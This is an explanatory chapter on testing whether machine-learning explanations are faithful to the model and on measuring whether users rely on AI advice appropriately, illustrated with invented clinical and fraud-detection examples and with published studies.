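The dermatology trials showed that people can find an explanation convincing even when the prediction it supports is wrong. Users have little chance of judging whether an explanation is true to the model, because they see one case at a time and can't rerun the model with something changed. Developers can rerun it, and they should test the explanation this way before any user sees it. The checks below start with those that take the least work, and an explanation that fails an early check needs fixing before the later ones are worth running.

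### A model with a known answer

The first step is to run the explanation software on a model simple enough that the right answer can be worked out by hand. The invented deterioration score is suitable if it is given a fourth input that the formula ignores, such as the patient's bed number. With the no-risk-factors baseline, SHAP should reproduce the earlier values of 25, 20 and 5 and give the bed number 0. Because the software can run all 16 combinations of inputs, any other result means a mistake in the code or the settings.

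Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, report that the standard LIME software stores two copies of its coefficients for models that predict a number, one with the signs reversed. When they read the coefficients in the obvious way, every explanation was reversed, so factors that raised the prediction seemed to lower it. They now check for this error by running LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with one input and confirming that the input's coefficient is positive.

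*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of small hand-built networks for testing explanations, each with one awkward behaviour. In some, one input cancels another's effect, as when a normal temperature is no longer reassuring because the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. Running common explanation methods on these networks exposed a discrepancy in a popular software library. To test heat maps, developers can train a network on images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label, and check that the map marks that object.

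A pass shows that the software works on simple models, but the hospital's model may have correlated inputs and interactions that the test model lacks.

### Resetting the model's weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made the heat maps again after each step. If a map stays the same even after all the weights have been replaced, it can't be describing what the network learned.

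Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels, failed because its maps hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes and needs no training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had lost their learned weights, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once. Someone comparing the maps by eye could have missed that change, so developers should also measure how similar the maps are.

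In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and retrained the network until it had memorised them. This version also works for tree models, which have no weights to reset. If a deterioration model trained on shuffled outcomes gets the same explanations as the real model, those explanations don't reflect anything the real model learned about deterioration.

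Whether a method fails the test can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with more than one object, and guided backpropagation passed. One likely reason is that almost any map of a single-object image will mark that object. A pass is also weak evidence, because a method that produced random noise would pass by giving a different map after the reset.

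### Repeated runs and tiny changes

Once repeated runs give the same top factors, developers should make tiny changes to the inputs. Changing the invented patient's breathing rate from 26 to 27 leaves the score at 55, so the explanation should stay the same, but changing it from 21 to 20 cuts the score from 55 to 25, so the explanation should change too. The usual measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation that can result from changing the input by no more than a small, fixed distance.

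An unstable explanation can still be accurate. If a model ignores a measurement up to 100 and responds to it above that, a gradient-based method will give very different explanations for patients just below and just above 100. Averaging the explanations of nearby cases makes them more stable. Sarpong and Commey note that, under certain conditions, this doesn't worsen their average fidelity over the neighbourhood. But for a patient close to the alert threshold, the average would mix explanations for patients who set off the alert with explanations for patients who don't.

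Stability is also easy to achieve without fidelity, since a display that listed the same three factors for everyone would be perfectly stable. When Selbæk and Hammer ranked four explanation methods on the same model and data, the ranking by max-sensitivity, a measure of stability, had almost no correlation (0.035) with the ranking by how well each explanation reproduced the model's predictions.

### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

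If an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, removing them in that order should make the score fall quickly. For the invented patient, SHAP with the no-risk-factors baseline ranks low blood pressure (P) first, then fast breathing (R), then age (G). Removing them in that order lowers the score from 55 to 20, then 10, then 5, a mean of 11.7 over the three removals. With the baseline patient who already has low blood pressure, the order is R, G, P, and the scores are 25, 20 and 5, a mean of 16.7. The average over all six possible orders is 17.2, so the second ranking looks hardly better than a random order.

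It scores worse only because the test replaces each input with its value in the other baseline. If "removing" blood pressure means setting it to the second baseline's value, which is low, the result reverses:

| Values used as replacements | Order of removal | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk factors | P, R, G | 20, 10, 5 | 11.7 |
| No risk factors | R, G, P | 25, 20, 5 | 16.7 |
| Low blood pressure only | P, R, G | 55, 25, 20 | 33.3 |
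| Low blood pressure only | R, G, P | 25, 20, 20 | 21.7 |

The test should therefore use the same baseline as the explanation. Otherwise developers may reject a correct explanation because it answers a different question.

With images, whether the test works can depend on what replaces the deleted parts. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) deleted patches of breast MRI scans and measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence, which is lower when confidence falls faster. When they painted the patches black, Grad-CAM's order scored 0.347 and a random order 0.355. The black was darker than anything in the real scans, and the artefacts probably disrupted the network wherever they appeared. When they instead made the network ignore the deleted patches, Grad-CAM's order scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512.

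An explanation fails if, over many past cases, its ranking of the inputs does no better than a random ranking. Developers have to score a random ranking too, because a score can look good without that comparison. In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026), random explanations scored between 0.56 and 0.65 on a fidelity metric for three synthetic datasets, while LIME and SHAP scored between 0.62 and 0.86.

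Passing the test doesn't show that a ranking is the only good one. For the invented patient, the orders P, G, R and R, P, G both have a mean of 13.3, although they put different factors first. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) also found, with real databases, two methods whose rankings differed noticeably (a similarity of 0.68) but whose fidelity scores were nearly the same.

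### When fidelity metrics disagree

Deletion is one of many fidelity metrics. Sufficiency reverses it by keeping only the top inputs and checking that the score stays high. Infidelity is the squared difference between the change an attribution predicts and the actual change. For example, the Shapley value of 25 for low blood pressure predicts that the score will fall by 25 points if the pressure becomes normal, but it falls by 35. If breathing becomes normal too, the attribution predicts a fall of 45, and the score does fall by 45. An explanation's infidelity therefore depends on which changes the tester tries.

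Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example in which three metrics each favour a different explanation. The model has four inputs and a score of 20:

| Top two inputs in the explanation | Infidelity, removing one input at a time (lower is better) | Score with only those two kept (higher is better) | Score with those two deleted (lower is better) |
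|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 1 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **7** | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | **1** |

Some researchers argue that the metrics for testing whether an explanation is true to the model test different claims. A list of top factors could mean that the prediction depends on them, that they would be enough to produce it, or that each would change it by a stated amount. Before choosing a metric, developers have to decide which of these their users will take the list to mean.

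The choice affects which reasons a letter gives a refused borrower. In another of Shanklin and colleagues' examples, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a letter with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But if the figure for credit use was wrong, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either listed item, and the applicant would have no reason from the letter to check it. Testing one change at a time would catch this, but it would give no weight to either of two faults that could each trigger the same penalty alone, because fixing one would leave the penalty in place.

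Benchmarks show that only some fidelity metrics agree with each other. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 explanation methods to four document-reading models, using eight datasets. Five fidelity metrics, including deletion and sufficiency, ranked the methods similarly. A sixth, sensitivity-n, correlated moderately with those five, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with them. Monotonicity is a pass-or-fail test, and slight noise made nearly every explanation fail it.

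Agreement between the five tests is only limited reassurance, because they all altered the input and used the same replacement values as the explanations. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall, but this may be partly because it resembles the tests, since it also works by covering parts of the input.

Selbæk and Hammer tested the metrics themselves. They damaged explanations of models trained on 13 real datasets by known amounts and counted how often each metric gave the undamaged version the better score. Guessing would achieve 50%:

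| Metric | Average over all kinds of damage | Shuffled explanations only |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 32.4% | 28.3% |

Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of inputs and checks whether the score falls more when the removed group has a larger total attribution. Shuffling assigned effects to the wrong input values but kept the sizes of the effects, which may be why infidelity did not detect it. Sparseness and complexity give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, and noise tends to exaggerate a few inputs. A short explanation may be easier to read, but its shortness isn't evidence of fidelity.

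For tables of patient data, it is therefore better to start with faithfulness correlation than with infidelity, and to run a deletion test as well. Developers still have to run both tests on their own model, because a good result published for SHAP elsewhere may not carry over to a hospital's records. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared three explanation methods on 32 datasets and concluded that the quality of explanations depended mainly on the dataset.

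### Editing the facts behind a written rationale

Developers can test a written rationale by editing the facts it cites and running the model again. Suppose a language model recommends urgent review and cites low blood pressure. The developers change the reading from 95 to 125 everywhere in the record and correct any note that describes the patient as hypotensive. Because the model's answers vary, they run each version 30 times. If the model recommends urgent review 28 times before the edit and 27 times after, the rationale has failed the test, because changing the blood pressure barely affected the recommendation.

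Developers should also edit facts that the rationale omits. If deleting a colleague's remark, "probably sepsis", cuts the number of recommendations from 28 to 6, the rationale has left out the main influence. When a language model has only justified a prediction that another model made, they need to rerun the model that made the prediction.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to explain odd behaviour in language models. Google's Gemma misdescribed code that picks a random number, and the researchers suspected that the input names "max" and "min" had misled it. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses with those names and in 1 of 30 after they renamed the inputs "a" and "b". They counted a suspected cause as confirmed if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as refuted if the change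 was 15 points or less. A hospital could adopt similar cut-offs. The researchers also found that three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help another AI predict which edits would matter.

Some rationales state what would have changed the answer, and developers can test this by making the change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked language models how to alter cases in tables of data so that their answers would change, then had the models judge the altered cases from scratch. The alterations nearly always changed the answer when the models were free to choose large ones. When the researchers asked for the smallest alteration that would change the answer, most of the alterations didn't change it.

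Building these checks into a system seems to help. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that reviews money-laundering alerts and cites evidence. Checking its explanations against altered cases raised its score from 0.57 to 0.76 on a test that removes the cited evidence. The share of its suggested changes that altered the decision rose from 0.41 to 0.58, so about four in ten still didn't.

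Passing the test shows that a fact affects the answer, but the model may use that fact for a different reason from the one stated in the explanation. Because several facts can support the same answer, developers should edit closely related facts together before concluding that the model ignored them.

### Why a faithful explanation can look wrong

A faithful explanation matches how the model works, but readers judge plausibility by what they already believe. A faithful explanation is also plausible to experts only when the model uses the evidence as they would. For example, a deterioration model might add 30 points to a patient's risk score whenever a nurse has ordered extra blood tests, because nurses order them for patients they are worried about. A faithful explanation would list the blood tests first, which doctors would probably find odd. An explanation that listed low blood pressure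 first would seem sensible but be false. A hospital that asked doctors to choose between the two would keep the false one, and might never learn that its model mostly reflects the nurses' existing concerns.

An expert's rating measures how well the explanation matches the expert's view of the case, and probably also how clearly it is written. A low rating can result from a problem with the model, the explanation or both, and the rating alone doesn't show which. Ratings are more useful after the explanation has passed fidelity checks, because an odd explanation is then a reason to investigate the model.

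Making an explanation more plausible may not improve its fidelity. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain-tumour classifier to produce consistent Grad-CAM maps for flipped or cropped versions of the same scan. The strongest point of the map then fell inside the tumour 36% of the time, up from 27%. Results on fidelity were mixed. The score for restoring pixels in order of importance improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the score for deleting them worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and the score for removing whole regions did not change. Earlier research had shown that a model can identify the type of tumour in this dataset from parts of the scan outside the tumour, so a map that marks those parts may accurately show what the model used even if it looks wrong to a radiologist.

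An explanation can be faithful to the model without being useful. Kenny and colleagues point out that metrics computed without users are weak evidence of whether an explanation helps anyone. Fidelity checks can still rule out explanations that misdescribe the model, so developers don't have to test those with nurses and doctors.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes |
|---|---|
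| An input the model ignores gets a contribution | A software error, or a method that shares credit between correlated inputs |
| Every factor points the wrong way | Reversed signs in the software's output |
| The heat map barely changes after a weight reset | The method traces edges in the image, or one object dominates it |
| The top factor changes between identical runs | Too few samples |
| The explanation jumps after a tiny change but the score doesn't | A bend in the model near this case, or an unstable method |
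| Deletion does no better than a random order | Different baselines in the test and the explanation, unrealistic replacement values, or a wrong ranking |
| Editing a cited fact changes nothing | Another fact supports the same answer, or the model didn't use the cited one |
| Experts like the explanation but it fails the checks | It reflects medical knowledge instead of the model's calculation |
| It passes the checks but experts find it odd | The model relies on a shortcut, or on a real pattern the experts don't know |

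## Measuring when users follow the system and when they should

An explanation that passes every fidelity check can still lead people to worse decisions. Researchers often test for this by comparing users' accuracy with and without the explanation, or by asking users how much they trust the system. Neither measure shows whether the explanation helps people catch the model's errors, which requires looking separately at cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

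### Why accuracy is not enough

If a model is more accurate than its users, almost anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that an explanation can improve decisions simply by getting people to follow the model more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, list eight earlier studies of explanations in which the model alone did better than people using it. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time.

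Counting how often users follow a model doesn't show whether they follow it when it is right. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a model is right in seven of ten yes-or-no cases, and the user accepts its advice in seven. If those are the seven correct cases, all ten decisions will be right. If the user accepts all three wrong answers and only four of the correct ones, four decisions will be right.

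### Switching and holding

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure reliance by having each user decide twice, once alone and once after seeing the AI's advice. This gives two rates:

- **Switch rate:** among cases where the user was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the user switches to the AI's answer.
- **Hold rate:** among cases where the user was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user keeps the right answer.

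Schemmer and colleagues call the switch rate relative AI reliance and the hold rate relative self-reliance. A low switch rate means under-reliance, and a low hold rate means over-reliance. Someone who copies the AI every time has a switch rate of 100% and a hold rate of 0%, so a study has to report both rates.

Neither rate includes cases where the user's first answer matches the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that in those cases it is unclear whether the user relied on the AI or simply agreed with it.

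### One hundred patients

Suppose nurses judge whether each of 100 patients is deteriorating. The AI is correct for 80 patients, and the nurses' first answers are correct for 70. The AI's errors are independent of the nurses' errors, so the AI is correct in 56 of the 70 cases the nurses get right and in 24 of the 30 they get wrong. When the AI agrees with the nurses, they keep their answer.

| Nurse's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Right in the end, without explanation | Right in the end, with explanation |
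|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 12 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **78** | **80** |

The explanation raises the switch rate from 50% to 75% but lowers the hold rate from 71% to 43%. Nurses make six more helpful switches and four more harmful ones, abandoning a right answer eight times instead of four. They get two more cases right overall, but they could have got 80 right by always copying the AI. If a harmful switch does more than 1.5 times as much damage as a helpful one prevents, the nurses are better off without the explanation.

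The result also depends on how accurate the AI is. If it is right about only 60 patients, the four groups contain 42, 18, 28 and 12 cases. With the same switch and hold rates, the nurses end with 71 right answers without the explanation (42 + 9 + 20) and 67.5 with it (42 + 13.5 + 12). At these rates, the explanation helps only if the AI is right more than about 73% of the time. Nurses might learn to distrust a worse model, which would change the rates, but a hospital shouldn't assume this. Studies should therefore report the counts for all four groups so a hospital can redo the calculation with its own model's accuracy.

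Without the nurses' first answers, researchers could count only how often the nurses ended up agreeing with the AI. By that measure, the explanation would raise agreement from 85% to 92.5% when the AI was right and from 50% to 70% when it was wrong. These figures show the direction of both effects but understate their size, because they include the cases where the nurses already agreed with the AI. But Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions don't include a first answer, and that people may stick to an answer once they have given it.

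### The same pattern with real users

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, measured both rates in 274 people who identified birds in 12 photographs. The AI was right about seven of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see its answer alone or with one of three explanations:

| Display | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Switch rate | Hold rate |
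|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| SHAP highlights | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Similar photographs with SHAP highlights | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

People who saw the combined explanation switched more often and held less often than those who saw only the AI's answer, as in the invented example. The AI was right only 58% of the time, and the group with the explanation was less accurate after advice, though it had also been slightly less accurate before. Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that any of the explanations improved reliance, and they linked the displays that included similar photographs to more acceptance of wrong advice.

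The individual rates are rough because, with 12 photographs and a first accuracy of about 60%, each person had only about three chances to switch and three to hold. Casolin and colleagues calculated the rates for each person and then averaged them, so that people who made many mistakes at first would not dominate the switch rate. Averaging can give a different result from pooling. If one person doesn't take their only chance to switch and another takes two out of two, the pooled rate is 67% but the average is 50%. When someone had no chances, the researchers entered 50%, a guess about behaviour they didn't observe.

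Explanations don't always produce this pattern. Casolin and colleagues report that in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with 200 people, highlighting important features raised the switch rate without significantly changing the hold rate. That is closer to what a developer would want, although a non-significant change doesn't rule out some extra over-reliance.

### Weight of advice

When users estimate a number, they can move part of the way towards the AI's estimate. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

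weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's estimate − first estimate|

Suppose a nurse first puts a patient's risk at 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 55%, and settles on 45%. The nurse has moved 15 of the 25 percentage points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 15/25 = 0.6. The weight would be 0 if the nurse ignored the AI and 1 if the nurse adopted its estimate.

The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the AI's, and it can become very large when the two are close. A nurse who moved from 30% to 15%, away from the AI, would also get 0.6. Without the absolute-value signs, the result would be −0.6, which distinguishes movement away from the AI from movement toward it.

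Whether a high weight is good depends on how accurate the AI's estimate is compared with the user's. Suppose a sonographer first estimates a baby's gestational age at 150 days and the model estimates 170. If the true age is 165, the best weight is 15/20 = 0.75, but if it is 150, the best weight is 0. Researchers should therefore report the final error, and report the weight separately for cases where the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the user's first estimate and cases where it was further away.

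### What people say about trust

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something people do. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who doesn't trust a bank adviser but decides that taking the advice is still best. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty also collected opinions, such as ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness. Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings don't necessarily show whether people follow the AI when they should. For example, people may give a system high trust ratings because it agrees with them.

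Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, compared ratings with behaviour in 208 people who checked eight factual claims. Everyone saw a language model's verdict and its certainty, and could open two source documents. Two groups also saw a written explanation, either of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research:

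| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rating (out of 5) | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, but there were no statistically significant differences in how often they used the verdict or in their trust ratings. Most participants read the source documents, which may have reduced the explanations' influence.

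People who reported more trust used the AI's verdicts more often, but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in use (a correlation of 0.425). Even a perfect correlation would not show that people follow the AI in the right cases. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many studies treat trust and reliance as interchangeable. Readers should therefore check whether a study measured "reliance" with a questionnaire or from people's decisions.

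### More acceptance, right or wrong

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiments so that people couldn't do well just by copying the AI. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the LSAT. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT.

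In all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than people alone or the AI alone. Explanations added no significant improvement. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with only the answer and confidence, and 88% with an explanation of the AI's answer. On the beer and LSAT tasks, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

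Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on this task were easy for people to spot. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so a few obvious mistakes may have taught them to be careful.

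The researchers also tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI improves a decision only if the user can find the right answer without it. For beer reviews, 53% of participants found these explanations useful when a person had written them and 38% when the AI had generated them, but the human-written explanations did not lead to significantly better decisions.

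These were short online tasks with small cash bonuses, and a doctor may have more knowledge with which to check an explanation. The design is still a strong test of what explanations add, because the comparison group saw the AI's confidence as well as its answer.

### Following too often or in the wrong cases

The switch and hold rates can make a sensible user look careless. If the nurses in the invented example could not tell which of the AI's answers were wrong, they would do best to copy every answer. They would get 80 cases right, but their hold rate would be zero.

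Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare users with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best possible use of it. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the user ends up with the AI's answer. The user's shortfall from the ideal then has two parts:

- **Reliance loss** comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. It is the gap between the ideal score and the best score possible at the user's reliance level.
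- **Discrimination loss** comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. It is the gap between the best score possible at the user's reliance level and the user's actual score.

Guo and colleagues divide both gaps by the largest possible improvement from combining the user and the AI, compared with the better of the two alone. If the nurses' information were good enough to identify every error, the ideal score would be 94, because both answers are wrong in six cases. The AI alone scores 80, so the divisor is 14.

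| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which nurses choose the AI's answer | 16 of 38 | 26 of 38 |
| Best score possible at that reliance level | 86 | 92 |
| Actual score | 78 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 8/14 = 0.57 | 2/14 = 0.14 |
| Discrimination loss | 8/14 = 0.57 | 12/14 = 0.86 |

The ideal nurse would choose the AI's answer in 24 of the 38 disagreements. With the explanation, the nurses choose it close to 24 times, but more often in the wrong cases than before. Telling them that the AI is right 80% of the time might have increased their reliance as much, without explaining each case.

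Guo and colleagues applied this method to Bansal and colleagues' LSAT data. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the gap between their performance and the ideal came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail, rather than raise or lower their trust in general.

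The ideal score is hard to estimate because nobody knows exactly how much a perfect reasoner could learn from each question. Guo and colleagues' main estimate treats every case as fully distinguishable, which makes the ideal score too high and can exaggerate discrimination loss. They report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions.

A simpler check compares how explanations change people's responses to right advice and to wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance, meaning following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. People corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The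 paper therefore warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

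## Designing a study with the people who will decide

A hospital or company that wants to test whether an explanation helps with its own cases has to choose who takes part, which cases they see, which display each group gets and what counts as success. These choices can change the result. Two studies of fraud detection used the same retailer, model, explanation methods and three analysts, but when the analysts saw the model's score, they were less accurate in one study and more accurate in the other.

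### How realistic the study should be

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe three levels of evaluation. A functionally grounded test, such as deleting the top-ranked inputs, involves no people. A human-grounded test gives people a simplified task, as in the apartment-pricing experiments. An application-grounded study has the real professionals do their real task. For a diagnostic system, *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) suggests asking doctors to make diagnoses with the system's help and comparing the results with a reasonable baseline.

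Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the evaluation should match the claim. A developer who claims that doctors diagnose better with a heat map needs to test it with doctors, but one who claims only that the map reflects what a network computed does not. Tests without doctors suit early work, when there are many possible displays and most will turn out to be poor.

Past cases are usually a better choice than live ones for a first application-grounded study. Nobody gets hurt if a display misleads the participants, and every group can judge the same patients. It is also harder to tell whether an alert was correct in a live case, because a nurse who responds to a correct alert may prevent the deterioration and make the alert look false. But a nurse reading an old record can't go and look at the patient.

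### Participants and cases

Both fraud studies took place at a large online retailer whose model scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. The system approves payments below 500 and rejects those above 617, and analysts review most of the ones in between. Jesus and colleagues recruited three professional analysts who already used the system and showed them only payments from this middle range. This was the right choice because analysts never see the obvious cases, so an explanation that works only on those would not help them.

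But they also selected the payments so that half were fraudulent, when the real share in this range is about 15%. The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last recalculates accuracy for 15% fraud, assuming that the analysts would have caught the same share of frauds and rejected the same share of legitimate payments:

| Display | Accuracy, half fraud | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments rejected | Accuracy, 15% fraud |
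|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 77.0% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 72.1% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 78.1% |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 80.5% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 79.5% |

When half the payments are fraudulent, the analysts appear to perform best without any help from the model, but at 15% fraud they appear to do better with any of the explanations. The real effect of changing the mix could be larger or smaller, because analysts who saw more fraud than usual might become more suspicious. An analyst who expected the usual rate would also have approved too many payments in this sample, for reasons unrelated to the display.

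The share of AI errors in a study should also match what participants would see at work. At Stanford about one deterioration alert in five was correct, so nurses in a study of such alerts should see mostly false ones. Researchers can affect how participants treat the AI's advice if they add or remove cases where it is wrong, which they are often tempted to do to get enough of each kind. People who have just seen the AI fail on five cases out of eight, as the stroke therapists did, will probably be more suspicious of its next answer than they would be at work. Reporting results separately for right and wrong advice lets a hospital recalculate the total for its own system, but it doesn't remove this effect.

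### The groups to compare

A 2018 study at the University of Washington tested Prescience, a system that predicts low blood oxygen during surgery and explains the risk with SHAP. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that five anaesthesiologists judged the risk from records of past operations, with and without the system. The anaesthesiologists did better with the system, which showed them both the prediction and the explanation, but none of them saw the prediction alone.

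Suppose doctors foresee 20 of 100 episodes of low oxygen unaided and 35 with the full display. If they would have foreseen 34 with the prediction alone, the explanation added one. If they would have foreseen 25, it added ten, and if 38, it reduced the total by three. The study didn't test the prediction alone, so it can't show which of these is true. The University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) nevertheless includes a quotation saying that the system gives doctors the reasons for its warnings, which "enables the doctor to make better treatment decisions". That may be true, but the study didn't test it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reports that SHAP has become the dominant method in the specialty and that there is still no standard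 framework for evaluating explanations.

If a team can run only two groups, one should normally see the AI's prediction alone and the other should see the prediction with an explanation. A group without AI is worth adding when nobody has shown that the predictions help. Jesus and colleagues needed such a group to find that their analysts were most accurate without the score.

A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about the prediction. Including one in a study matters because any extra text or colour may make people slow down and think, whatever its content. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that LIME picked out raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and highlighting random words,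 the placebo, raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Without the placebo group, the whole 10-point gain would have seemed to come from LIME's choice of words.

Amarasinghe and colleagues used two kinds of placebo explanation in the later fraud study. One listed randomly chosen model inputs, so each line looked plausible. The other listed true but useless facts, such as the last digit of the card number. Both used the same red and green colours as the real explanations, assigned at random. Analysts saw the two kinds mixed together so that they wouldn't get used to seeing one obviously useless explanation after another. A hospital could use placebos with past cases, but it would be hard to justify showing nurses a fake explanation for a patient in their care.

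### Counting what errors cost

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally. If 15% of payments are fraudulent, an analyst who approved every payment would catch no fraud but would still be right 85% of the time, which is more often than the analysts were with any display in the later study.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the money lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

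loss = [ Σ (β + δλ)v over rejected legitimate payments + Σ αv over approved frauds ] / Σ (1 + λ)v over all legitimate payments

Here v is the value of a payment, and λ is the customer's expected future business as a multiple of v. A customer whose payment is wrongly rejected may try another card, so the sale is lost only with probability β, and the customer with probability δ. Approving a fraudulent payment costs α times its value.

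As an example, take two legitimate payments of $100 and $900 and a fraudulent one of $200, with λ = 1, β = 0.5, δ = 0.5 and α = 2. Perfect decisions would earn 2 × $1,000 = $2,000. An analyst who makes one mistake is right about two payments out of three, whichever mistake it is:

| The one mistake | Money lost | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the $100 sale | (0.5 + 0.5 × 1) × $100 = $100 | 5% | 67% |
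| Rejecting the $900 sale | (0.5 + 0.5 × 1) × $900 = $900 | 45% | 67% |
| Approving the $200 fraud | 2 × $200 = $400 | 20% | 67% |

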